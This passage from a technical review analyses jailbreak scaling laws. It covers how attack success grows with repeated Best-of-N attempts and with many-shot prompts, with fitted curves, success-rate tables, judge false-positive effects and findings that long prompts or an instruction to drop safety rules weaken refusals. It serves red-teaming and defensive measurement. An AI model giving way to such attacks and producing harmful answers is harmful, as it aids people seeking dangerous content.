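The attack's design is a better reason to expect an exponential on each request, because it makes each attempt an independent draw. There is also better evidence that requests vary in difficulty. When Hughes and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-4o-mini, the rankings of requests largely agreed. If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, p, the order would be random and the rankings would be unrelated.

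Schaeffer and colleagues estimated p for each request and fitted a Kumaraswamy distribution to find the shape of the mixture. This distribution is closely related to the Beta and has the same kind of tail. They had to add an upper limit on p, because the highest value in a set was often only 1 or 10 per cent. The fitted curves matched the data well. The exponents they implied agreed closely with the slopes of the success curves for the maths problems, but less closely for jailbreaks, which the team attributes to the early stopping.

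No fit of this kind can show the far end of the tail, because a request that fails 10,000 times could have a p of one in 20,000 or one in a billion. The shape of the distribution there comes from the formula the researchers chose. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an earlier fitting method, which divides the range of p into steps, put too much weight on the left tail when the true distribution was uniform.

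The Beta distribution, which Feng and colleagues also assume for jailbreaks, is convenient but doesn't always fit. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that disguises requests as code against a defended Llama model. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely. Even with an allowance for requests that can never succeed, their fitted Beta gave a success rate of 55 per cent at 100 attempts, while the measured rate was 67 per cent.

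Repeated attempts do not produce a power law on every model. In the Best-of-N data, failures on Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no left tail of very hard requests to slow the average decline. Hughes and colleagues report a 94 per cent success rate for the same model, probably because their figure excludes answers that the judge flagged and human reviewers then rejected. Both results come from only 159 requests, so the list could be missing a rarer kind of very hard request by chance.

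Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why a set of requests would have a power-law tail. One is that people who build benchmarks try to include a range of difficulty, without too many items that are trivial or hopeless. The other is that researchers may pay more attention to results that form a neat pattern, so power laws are over-represented in the literature. If either is right, the exponent partly reflects how people choose and report tests, as well as how well a model refuses.

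### Could the attempts be the cause instead?

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) derives the same power law for maths and coding problems. Levi assumed that a model's chance of failing varies between problems according to a Beta distribution, then fitted the resulting curve to Brown and colleagues' data and found a typical exponent of about 0.35. The formula also includes a ceiling on success, for models that would never solve every problem. A follow-up, *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), derives a similar power law in a simple linear model, where the results of repeated attempts depend on how much training the model has had.

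Levi also tried a different explanation, in which all problems are equally hard but the attempts are not independent. Each attempt counts for less than the one before because the language model keeps making related mistakes. If the i-th attempt counts as 1/i of an independent one, 10,000 attempts amount to only about ten independent ones, and the failure rate again follows a power law. The general form of this explanation also fitted the measured curves well.

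A success curve alone therefore cannot show whether the requests vary in difficulty or the attempts overlap. The difference matters to a defender because, if overlap were the cause, an attacker could speed up the attack on every request by varying the attempts more. For Best-of-N, the random design and the repeatable rankings both suggest that varied difficulty is the main cause. Overlap is more plausible where someone sends the same prompt repeatedly at a low temperature.

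### When −log(ASR) and 1 − ASR agree

The derivation gives a power law for 1 − ASR, but Hughes and colleagues fitted theirs to −log(ASR), which is close to 1 − ASR only near full success. If x is the unbroken share, then

−log(1 − x) = x + x²/2 + x³/3 + …

When x is small, the first term dominates, so the theorems hold for both measures at large N but do not cover the early part of a curve.

In the Beta example, where the true exponent is 0.4, the slope between 10 and 100 attempts is 0.47 for −log(ASR) and 0.35 for 1 − ASR. Between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, the slopes are 0.41 and 0.40. The next table gives the slopes over the same 1,000 to 10,000 range for five models, calculated from Hughes and colleagues' published success rates.

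| Model | ASR@10,000 | Exponent from −log(ASR) | Exponent from 1 − ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The two columns nearly agree for GPT-4o-mini, so its exponent may describe the left tail fairly well. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, half of the requests are still unbroken and the two exponents are far apart. The exponent based on 1 − ASR is also still rising; it was 0.10 over the previous factor of ten. −log(ASR) does follow a straight line in the data for that model, but the derivation does not predict it.

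On Gemini 1.5 Flash, each of the last two tenfold increases in attempts broke about the same share of the requests. This would also happen if the values of p were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Schaeffer and colleagues show that such a spread, with a lower limit on p, eventually leads to exponential decay. The data up to 10,000 attempts fit both a power law and this spread, but the two have very different implications for an attacker who can make a million attempts.

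### The budget for one request

An attacker usually wants an answer to a particular request, and the benchmark's exponent does not describe how the chance of success on that request grows with attempts. For any single request with a small p, a 50 per cent chance of success takes about 0.7/p attempts and a 90 per cent chance takes about 2.3/p, or 3.3 times as many. In the Beta example, by contrast, breaking half of the set takes 18 attempts per request and breaking 90 per cent takes about 1,170, or 65 times as many.

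The number of attempts needed also differs enormously between requests in the same set. In the same example, a request with a p of 10 per cent has an even chance of succeeding within seven attempts. About 5 per cent of the requests have a p below 0.01 per cent, and these need more than 6,900 attempts for an even chance.

The average number of attempts needed to break a request isn't a useful budget. It equals the sum of the shares of requests still unbroken after 0, 1, 2 and more attempts, and that sum grows without limit when b is 1 or less. On a real list, the average is finite as long as every request can be broken, but a few of the hardest requests determine most of it. If testers stop at 10,000 attempts, their average depends heavily on that cutoff. The median is much more stable, although it describes only the request in the middle of the list.

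The curve also depends on which requests are on the list. Suppose a developer doubles the Beta set by adding requests that all break on the first attempt. The unbroken share halves at every N and the exponent remains 0.4, but the number of attempts per request needed to break 90 per cent of the list falls from about 1,170 to about 200, even though the model is no weaker. Removing the hardest requests would also change the curve's form, by making its end exponential. *Escaping Alignment* points out that the average over any finite list is a sum of exponentials, which the hardest request eventually dominates, so the curve for any real list eventually becomes exponential anyway.

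The exponent is also specific to one attack, because changing the attack changes each request's p. With 100 attempts on Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues succeeded on 62 per cent of their requests using the original Best-of-N method and 97 per cent using the attack that disguises requests as code.

A developer worried mainly about one kind of request, such as help making a nerve agent, would need to measure p for those requests under each attack, because the benchmark's exponent would be the same whether they were the easiest on the list or among the hardest.

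## Does the power law hold at large budgets?

The exponent of a power law depends on the hardest requests, which tests measure least accurately. Two papers from 2026 disagree about how these requests affect the curve when the number of attempts, N, is large. One finds that failures decay exponentially if the attack is strong enough. The other finds that the exponent keeps rising with N, and attributes the exponential phase to small test sets. A developer who wants to state a safety margin as a number of attempts needs to know which is right, because the two curves imply very different numbers of attempts to break the last few per cent of requests.

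### A minimum chance of success

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) compared repeated attempts with and without an adversarial string injected into the request to make a refusal less likely. Two automated search methods, GCG and AutoDAN, produced the strings. The experiments covered models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, including instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models. The requests came from lists such as AdvBench, and another language model, Mistral-7B, judged the responses.

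Without an injected text, or with a weak one, failures followed a power law. With a strong one, they fell faster, and the team added an exponential factor:

1 − ASR@N ≈ A·N^(−b)·(1 − p_min)^N

Here p_min is the lowest per-request success probability that the set of requests approaches. If p_min is zero, the last factor equals 1 and the formula reduces to the power law. If p_min is above zero, the factor stays close to 1 until N approaches 1/p_min, then falls rapidly towards zero. With a p_min of 0.1 per cent, the factor is 0.90 at 100 attempts, 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.00005 at 10,000.

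The derivation requires only that attempts on the same request are independent and that the share of requests lying just above p_min shrinks as a power of the distance from it. The second assumption is the tail condition behind the ordinary power law, with p_min in place of zero. Schaeffer and colleagues had already derived a formula of the same form, with b equal to 1, for values of p spread evenly on a logarithmic scale above a lower limit.

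So the claim about strong attacks means that they leave no request almost perfectly safe. Halder and colleagues estimated p for each AdvBench request on Llama-3.2-3B and found that GCG moved the safe end of the distribution. On the much stronger GPT-4.5, the curve stayed close to a power law even under attack. They conclude that the curve's shape depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

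They also model jailbreaking as a spin glass, a material whose many tiny magnets pull on each other in conflicting ways, so that it can settle into many different arrangements. In their model, each arrangement stands for a response, similar arrangements form clusters, and some clusters count as unsafe. An injected text acts like a magnetic field that pulls the system towards the unsafe clusters. In a weak field, some requests remain almost perfectly safe, which gives a power law. A strong field gives every request some minimum chance of an unsafe response, which gives the exponential. The model has only two tokens and is far simpler than a real language model, so it shows that the mechanism is coherent but is little evidence that Llama works this way.

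### An exponent that keeps rising

In *Escaping Alignment*, the physicist Marco Biroli argues that even the power-law phase is an illusion. In this model, a harmful response has to get over a barrier with two parts. The first part belongs to the request and never changes. The second depends on the random variation of the request, and a higher temperature makes it easier to cross. The chance of success for one variation is

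p = e^(−(fixed part) − (variable part)/T)

where T is the temperature. Five parameters describe a model under a given attack. Two are the average and the spread of the fixed part over all requests. Two more are the average and the spread of the requests' susceptibility to variation, which sets how high the second part tends to be. The fifth is the correlation between the fixed part and the susceptibility.

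In ordinary Best-of-N, where each variation gets a single response, only the average and spread of −log p across requests matter, with p averaged over variations. In Biroli's model, −log p approximately follows a bell curve, so p is approximately log-normal.

This is enough to make the exponent keep rising, roughly in proportion to log N. After N attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those whose −log p is greater than log N. Each tenfold increase in N moves that threshold the same distance along the bell curve, but removes a larger fraction of the remaining requests than the previous increase did. Under the Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues use, the exponent also rises at first but then levels off.

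*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a paper on training language models by reinforcement learning, includes a theorem that covers both the power-law tail and a tail that vanishes at least as fast as e^(−c/p^α) as p approaches 0, with c and α above zero. With the second kind of tail, failures fall faster than any power law. A log-normal tail lies between the two, shrinking faster than any power of p but more slowly than e^(−c/p^α). Its failures also eventually fall below every power law.

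The spread of difficulty matters as much as its average, because it can reverse which of two models is more resistant as attempts increase. Suppose two models both have a median p of 1 per cent, but the spread of −log p is 0.5 in the first and 1.8 in the second, close to values that Biroli measured. After ten attempts per request, an attacker has succeeded on about 11 per cent of requests against the first model and 21 per cent against the second. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker has still failed on only 0.2 per cent of requests against the first, compared with 9 per cent against the second.

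### Predicting 10,000 attempts

Biroli tested the model on 400 AdvBench requests and two versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The fit used 100 random variations of each request. A separate run tried 10,000 new variations, with one response to each. Two automated judges, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier, labelled the responses, and a third set of labels counted only the responses that both flagged. The table gives the typical factor by which each curve missed the unbroken share between 100 and 10,000 attempts. A factor of 1.00 is a perfect prediction.

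| Model and judge | Barrier model | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, Granite | 1.22 | 1.64 | 20 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| Qwen 3B, both agree | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| Qwen 7B, Granite | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Qwen 7B, both agree | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The barrier model did best in every comparison. It also did better than the Beta when Biroli fitted both to half of the requests and predicted the other half. However, the fit used 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per request, three times as many as in the run it predicted. The result is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it does not show that a developer can learn that shape from a small number of responses.

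The measured exponent also drifted. On the 3B model with Granite as judge, it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The low starting value is weak evidence, because the slope of 1 − ASR is close to zero at the start of any curve, while success is still rare. The top of the range is also doubtful because of the length of the list and the quality of the judge.

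The 7B model gives a cleaner test, because no single request made up more than half of its unbroken share until after 5,000 attempts. With HarmBench as judge, its exponent was 0.13 at 30 attempts, 0.24 at 100, 0.37 at 300, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. Hughes and colleagues' formula, fitted to the first 100 attempts, would have given a slope between 0.13 and 0.28. The exponent rose fivefold, much more than their power law predicts, and shows no sign of levelling off.

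Biroli also found signs of the barrier inside the 3B model. A simple readout of the model's internal state before it began writing predicted fairly well which variations would succeed. Shifting the random noise slightly in the direction the readout linked to success raised the success rate from 5.6 to 16.4 per cent, and shifting it the opposite way lowered the rate to 2.2 per cent. Shifts in random directions had no effect. This supports the idea that each variation sets the height of a barrier, but it has little bearing on the left tail, which depends on how difficulty varies between requests.

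It is uncertain how far the result applies to commercial models. The models in the study had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and only the two Qwen models faced 10,000 attempts. Most of the attacks added random noise to the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input words inside it. An attacker who can only send text cannot do this. Biroli repeated the experiment with jumbled letters and random capitals like those of Hughes and colleagues, and the barrier model still fitted. But that run had only 100 variations of 100 requests, so the evidence for the drift at thousands of attempts comes only from attacks with embedding noise.

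Biroli also ran 200 HarmBench requests against the 3B model, with 1,950 variations for the test, but the result was less decisive. Under Granite's labels, the barrier model again predicted best. Under the stricter labels, 86 or 135 of the requests never succeeded, and all the curves predicted the result about equally well. It is hard to predict where a curve will end when it has fallen only a little.

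### When only the hardest request is left

Biroli attributes the exponential phase to the size of the test set, since the curve for any finite list of requests eventually becomes exponential. Once the hardest of P requests accounts for most of the unbroken share, that share is about (1 − p)^N / P after N attempts, where p is the chance that a single attempt breaks that request.

The power law changes to an exponential at around 1/p attempts, where p is the hardest request's success rate per attempt. On the 3B model with Granite as judge, all 400 requests succeeded at least 90 times in 10,000 attempts, so the lowest p was about 0.9 per cent and the change came near 111 attempts. The slope of an exponential on a log-log plot is about N·p, which grows with the number of attempts N, so the measured exponent in that run rose from about 2 to about 100. With HarmBench as judge, the barrier model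 predicts the change at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the run.

Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the log-normal curve until its hardest request accounted for most of the remaining failures. Larger subsets followed the curve for longer because they were more likely to contain a very hard request. If the exponential phase were a property of the language model, it would have started at the same N regardless of the number of requests. The same effect explains the unusually fast fall in failures on Llama 3 8B in the Best-of-N data.

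An unbroken share below 1/P is also hard to interpret. On a list of 400 requests, a share of 0.01 per cent means that an average of 0.04 requests remain unbroken. This number describes the odds that one particular request remains unbroken, and a developer can learn almost nothing from it about harmful requests that are not on the list.

This argument weakens the case of Halder and colleagues without refuting it. Biroli showed that a finite list can produce an exponential phase, and that it did so under random noise. But the barrier model does not cover attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN, which improve a text step by step, and a strong injected text might give every request a minimum chance of success. Running the subset test on those attacks could show which explanation is right. The exponential phase would stay at the same N as the list grew if the minimum is real, but would move to larger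 N if the phase comes from the finite list.

### False successes at large N

Judge error can produce the same exponential phase. If a judge mislabels one refusal in 1,000 as a success, independently each time, then by N = 1,000 about 63 per cent of the requests that the model always refuses will have at least one false success.

The test records a failure only when the attempt really fails and the judge marks it as a failure. If ε is the judge's false-positive rate, the measured chance of a failure is (1 − p)(1 − ε). After N attempts, the measured unbroken share is the true share multiplied by (1 − ε)^N, the same factor that a real minimum p would add. In the Beta example of a mixed set of requests, the true unbroken share is 26 per cent at 100 attempts, 11 per cent at 1,000 and 4 per cent at 10,000. With an ε of 0.1 per cent, the measured shares would be 24 per cent, 4 per cent and almost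 zero. The exponent between 100 and 1,000 attempts would double, from 0.39 to 0.78. False positives can therefore make a plain power law look like a curve whose exponent rises and which ends in exponential decay.

This happened in Biroli's own data. In a hand check of 500 responses from the 3B model, done without seeing the judges' labels, only 14 per cent of the responses flagged by Granite were harmful, compared with 79 per cent of those flagged by HarmBench and 88 per cent of those flagged by both. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 checked responses flagged by Granite alone were harmful. The early exponential phase under Granite, and probably much of the rise in the exponent to 2, are therefore due more to the judge than to the language model.

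HarmBench's labels are much better but still contain errors. Based on the hand check, its false positives made up about 0.06 per cent of all responses. If they are spread evenly across requests, that is enough to bend a curve after a few thousand attempts. The check covered only the 3B model, so it doesn't show how much of the milder drift on the 7B model has the same cause.

Other work suggests that the problem is common. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses from five attacks on four open models. An automated judge had flagged all of them as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437, or 22 per cent. (The paper swaps the percentages for responses that people did and did not judge harmful.) In one comparison on a small Gemma model, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but it had the lowest after the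 team multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. That correction uses the same share for all requests. False positives make up a larger part of the flags on hard requests, so the correction can fix the height of a curve while leaving its tail too steep.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes asking the judge about the same response several times and counting a success only if every verdict is "harmful". This removes random errors by the judge, but not errors it repeats every time. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. More attempts do not help either. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies models that rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests. If the tests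 sometimes pass faulty code, the false passes limit accuracy no matter how many attempts the model makes.

Removing false successes by hand can distort the curve in the opposite direction. Hughes and colleagues did not resume an attack after a reviewer rejected the flagged answer, which flattened the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 at large N. The distortion is greatest for hard requests. If each attempt has a 0.01 per cent chance of success and the judge's false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent, the first flagged answer is false about ten times out of eleven. The curve then levels off as if some requests could never succeed.

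The remedy is to keep making attempts after a flagged answer is rejected, and Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request. The number needed depends on how many of the judge's flagged answers are really harmful. If 14 per cent are, a tester has to read about 16 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a true success. At the 2 per cent that Biroli found on the hardest requests, the tester has to read about 114.

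### Three curves through the same two points

The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much these differences matter. In the Best-of-N data, attackers succeeded on 63 per cent of the requests within 1,000 attempts and 78 per cent within 10,000. The table extends three curves that pass through both points: the power law of Hughes and colleagues, a log-normal curve, and a power law with a minimum p of 1 in 100,000.

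| Success rate | Power law | Log-normal | Power law with a minimum p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 240,000 attempts | 140,000 | 56,000 |
| 95% | over 3 million | 1 million | 110,000 |
| 99% | over 1 billion | 34 million | 260,000 |

At 100 attempts, the three curves give success rates of 42, 46 and 45 per cent, and the measured rate was 41. This slightly favours the power law, but there were only 159 requests, and the bootstrap and the early stopping each distort the measured curve by about as much as these rates differ. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits another shape, a saturating exponential, to success against computing power.

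For small open models under random noise, the published data favour a rising exponent over a fixed one. For the commercial models of 2024, the data cannot show which of the three curves in the table fits best, because too many requests were still unbroken when the runs ended. A success curve alone also cannot show whether p has a real minimum or only appears to because the list of requests was short or the judge was careless. Telling these apart requires a longer list and a human check of the answers that broke the hardest requests.

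Within the measured range, the three curves give similar budgets, so a developer could quote the budget for a 75 per cent success rate with some confidence. At 99 per cent, the budgets differ by a factor of several thousand. The fixed power law gives the largest, so a developer who relies on it will overstate the safeguard's margin if either of the other two curves is correct.

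## How does success grow as examples fill the prompt?

Filling a prompt with examples of compliance raises p, so one attempt may be enough. Earlier researchers had tried a handful of examples, and Anil and colleagues published the version with hundreds in April 2024. They argued that models learn compliance from the examples the same way they learn any other task, and that this explains the power law in the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers.

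The law fits the measurements well. Using it to estimate how many examples an attacker needs is harder, because negative log-likelihood (NLL) is not a success rate and because later experiments showed that long prompts can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless.

### From 5 shots to 256

Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write the example questions and answers. They shuffled the examples, formatted them as a dialogue, added the real question at the end and sent everything as one query. Chat sites such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented conversation history, so the basic attack required API access.

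The main test put four kinds of malicious question to Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. Claude 2.0 also judged the answers, and its judgements matched human labels on about 98 per cent of 2,000 answers. The table gives the success rate with one attempt per question.

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
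| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The longest prompts came to nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens per shot, and the team saw no plateau up to that length. This is less clear for discrimination, because the rate rose by only three points between 128 and 205 shots.

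Even with 205 shots, the attack failed on the malicious questions between 27 and 61 per cent of the time. The paper describes the attack as failing completely with 5 shots, which fits the table, and working consistently with 256, which is true of two easier tests. In one, harmless questions gave the model an opening to insult the user, and it did so more than 90 per cent of the time at 256 shots. In the other, the model answered yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and it gave the malevolent answer almost every time after more than 128 shots.

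The comparison between developers also relies on an easy test, which asked for yes-or-no answers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Claude 2.0 all gave psychopathic answers nearly every time after about 128 shots. The evidence on dangerous requests comes from Claude 2.0 alone, though it includes a second experiment in which some of the team used separate code and the 200 standard HarmBench requests. Prompts with 128 shots succeeded on 31 per cent of those requests, compared with 2 per cent for the best earlier attack on the same model.

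### Topic, format and model size

An attacker who wants dangerous information may not have examples of it to put in the prompt, so Anil and colleagues tested whether examples on other topics would work. For questions about deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mixture of every topic except deception worked as well as examples of deception itself. For most of the other topics, leaving out the matching examples weakened the attack, though success still rose with the number of examples. If the model is learning from the examples, it seems to learn that the assistant answers anything only when the examples cover varied topics.

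The format of the dialogue mattered less. The team swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change moved the NLL curve up or down but didn't change its slope much. The unusual formats seemed to help the attack slightly, which the team suggests is because safety training had covered the standard format better. Since the attack also works with other labels, a filter that looked only for the usual ones would be easy to avoid.

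Greater size seemed to make models more vulnerable. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger shot exponents and needed fewer examples to reach a given NLL. But on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters had the same exponent regardless of size, and the larger ones differed only in having a lower floor.

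### How many shots does a target take?

The law that Anil and colleagues fitted is

NLL = C·n^(−γ) + K

At one shot the NLL is C + K, and it approaches K as n grows. With γ = 0.3, using ten times as many shots halves the gap between the NLL and K.

To find the number of shots for a target NLL, which we can call L, subtract K from both sides to get L − K = C·n^(−γ). Rearranging gives n^γ = C/(L − K), and so

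n = [C/(L − K)]^(1/γ)

The formula gives an answer only if L is above K. If K were 0.2 on a yes-or-no question, no prompt, however long, could raise the probability of the harmful answer above 82 per cent, because e^(−0.2) is 0.82.

When γ is small, the power 1/γ makes the number of shots needed very sensitive to C. With K = 0 and γ = 0.3, doubling C or halving the target NLL multiplies the shots by 2^(1/0.3), or about ten. The next table applies the formula to a yes-or-no question with C = 2 and K = 0, where one shot gives the harmful answer a probability of 14 per cent.

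| Shot exponent γ | Shots for 50% | Shots for 90% | Shots for 90% if C doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34 | 18,000 | 184,000 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 135 | 430 |
| 1 | 3 | 19 | 38 |

With γ = 0.3, the context window would limit the attacker before the power law did, because 18,000 examples would take up nearly a million tokens even at 50 tokens each. With γ = 1, the attacker would need 19 more examples if a defence doubled C.

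A plain power law also fails at n = 0, where it predicts an infinite NLL. Anil and colleagues tried a bounded version, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−γ) + K, which stays nearly flat until n approaches a fitted number of shots n_c and then falls like the plain law. It fit the personality test results better at small n, although the team acknowledges that an extra parameter would improve almost any fit. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) uses similar fitted laws to estimate how a model would respond to more shots than its context window can hold. These estimates depend heavily on K, which is hard to determine from data covering a short range of shots.

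### Why a law for NLL is not a law for success

The NLL of a long answer has two parts. The first is minus the logarithm of the chance that the model complies at all. The second is minus the logarithm of the chance that, having complied, it writes exactly the prewritten answer. An attacker cares about the first part, but the second is far larger.

In the deception results, success rose from 0.4 per cent at one shot to 37 per cent at 64. If all the questions were alike, that increase would lower the NLL by about 4.5. The team's plot for malicious questions runs from 400 to 560, so a change of 4.5 would hardly show. Most of the visible fall must therefore come from the second part, unless some questions started with an extremely small chance of success. As the examples accumulate, the model gets better at predicting their length, layout and vocabulary, which lowers the NLL even if the model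 is no more likely to comply.

The exponents differ as well. The values in that plot span a factor of 1.4 over a 64-fold increase in shots, so with K = 0 the shot exponent can be no more than about 0.1. The success rates do not follow a single exponent. If −log(ASR) were a power law in n, its slope on log-log axes would be constant, but for deception the slope is zero up to 4 shots, about 0.75 from 16 to 64, 0.6 from 64 to 128 and 1.6 from 128 to 205. An attacker's budget calculated from the NLL exponent would therefore be far off.

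*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that on Llama-3.1-8B, the NLL of harmful answers fell steadily as the number of examples grew, but the success rate stayed close to zero at most prompt lengths. The paper adds that NLL tends to fall as any context gets longer, which makes it a poor measure of an attack that works by lengthening the context.

On the yes-or-no tests the law does come close to describing success, but no attacker needs those questions answered.

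### Learning from examples

Anil and colleagues prefer in-context learning as the explanation. They gave the base model of Claude 2.0, the version before any safety training, increasing numbers of examples from six harmless question-answering tests, including trivia, logic and common sense. The NLL of the correct answers also followed power laws. If the same mechanism drives both the jailbreak and learning on these harmless tests, developers will find it hard to block the attack without also damaging in-context learning in general. In-context learning would also explain the results on model size, since Anil and colleagues note that larger models tend to learn better from context, at least on some tasks.

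The shared curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because a curve that appears almost everywhere cannot identify one mechanism. The paper mentions that other researchers had already found that the NLL of ordinary text falls as a power law in the number of tokens before it. The finding that varied examples, but not narrow ones, carry over to a new topic is more specific and fits learning well.

The team also showed how a power law could arise inside a network. In their simplified model, one component averages the information from all n examples. That average differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n, but deviations in opposite directions cancel over many prompts. This leaves a term proportional to 1/n, so the chance of success approaches its limit with an exponent of 1. The model predicts this exponent for every task and network, but the measured exponents vary.

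### Examples as evidence

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, to derive a different curve. Suppose a model gives some weight to two hypotheses, that the assistant in the text refuses harmful requests and that it complies. Before any examples, the complying hypothesis has a small prior probability ρ. Each example of compliance is more likely if the complying hypothesis is true, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of that hypothesis.

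If P₊ is the probability of an example under the complying hypothesis and P₋ its probability under the refusing one, the probability of one more such example after n of them is

[ρ·P₊^(m+1) + (1 − ρ)·P₋^(m+1)] / [ρ·P₊^m + (1 − ρ)·P₋^m]

Here m is n multiplied by a fitted coefficient, because some examples are more informative than others. As n grows, the first term in each bracket dominates and the probability approaches P₊.

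This curve has a different shape from a power law. With a prior of one in a million and examples that are each 1.1 times as likely under the complying hypothesis, the odds become even after 145 examples, since 1.1^145 is about a million. Moving from 1 per cent confidence to 99 per cent takes only 96 examples, so the change is fairly sudden. If safety training made the prior a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need 72 more examples, or 217 in total. Under the power law, a defence that raises C multiplies the number of examples needed. A developer who assumed the wrong law could greatly overestimate how much a defence had helped.

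The data are not enough to tell which law is right. Arora and colleagues first trained small models on artificial text whose true structure they knew. All the formulas they tried fitted the full curves about equally well. When they fitted only the first 5 per cent of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had an average error of about 5 per cent, against 6 for the power law and 11 for the bounded power law. On seven Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 16 per cent for the Bayesian law and 17 for the power law, and most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. The team says it has not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

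It used the law to compare Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the fitted curves, tuning lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but enough examples still made the complying hypothesis nearly certain. On this reading, tuning changes the model's starting probabilities but not what it can learn from the prompt.

Kim and colleagues tested the tuned version of the same model with up to 512 harmful examples and an ordinary opening instruction, and none of those prompts succeeded. The two results can both be right, because Arora's team measured the probability of prewritten text, while Kim's team had a judge read the answers the model produced. The two teams also used different examples. But using the fitted curve to forecast successful attacks would have given the wrong answer for this model.

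### Is it the examples or the length?

In Anil's experiments, more examples always meant a longer prompt. Kim and colleagues separated the effects of examples and length by filling context windows of up to 128,000 tokens with different material. They tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 requests that models had refused when asked directly, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

With an ordinary opening instruction, success hardly rose until the context window was nearly full. On Qwen2.5-7B it was 2 per cent at 128 harmful examples, 10 per cent at 256 and 92 per cent at 512, which filled the window. On Llama-3.1-70B it rose from 4 per cent at 256 examples to 78 per cent at 512. Over that last doubling, −log(ASR) fell with an exponent of almost 5 on Qwen and nearly 4 on Llama, which no smooth law fitted to the earlier points would have predicted.

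Model size did not have a consistent effect. The large Llama model was far more vulnerable than the two smaller ones, which is consistent with the learning account. Among the Qwen models, success at 512 examples fell as size increased, from 92 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 22 per cent at 14 billion and 4 per cent at 72 billion. Differences in safety training could explain either pattern.

The remaining tests opened with an instruction telling the model to drop its safety rules. Success then rose, fell and rose again as examples were added. On Llama-3.1-70B, it went from 3 per cent with no examples to 49 per cent with two, fell to zero at 16, and climbed to about 85 per cent at 512. The learning account does not easily explain the fall, because it implies that more examples of compliance should never make compliance less likely.

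Kim and colleagues then filled the same window with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. On Llama-3.1-70B the success rates were 88, 85 and 80 per cent, and the team concludes that prompt length matters more than the number of examples. This seems right for a full window, but at about 8,000 tokens the long, medium and short examples gave success rates of 6, 2 and 68 per cent. Neither the number of examples nor the number of tokens therefore predicts success across the whole range.

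They also varied what the examples contained. The table gives success rates with a nearly full window and the instruction to drop safety rules.

| Model | Harmful examples | Half harmful, half harmless | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85% | 68% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 50% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 2% |

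With shorter prompts, harmless examples often worked better than harmful ones. A single harmless example raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-70B from 3 to 83 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for a single harmful one. On the Llama models, meaningless placeholder text and a single repeated example both worked at least as well as a varied set of harmful examples. The team concludes that harmful content is unnecessary and that the weakness lies in how models handle long inputs.

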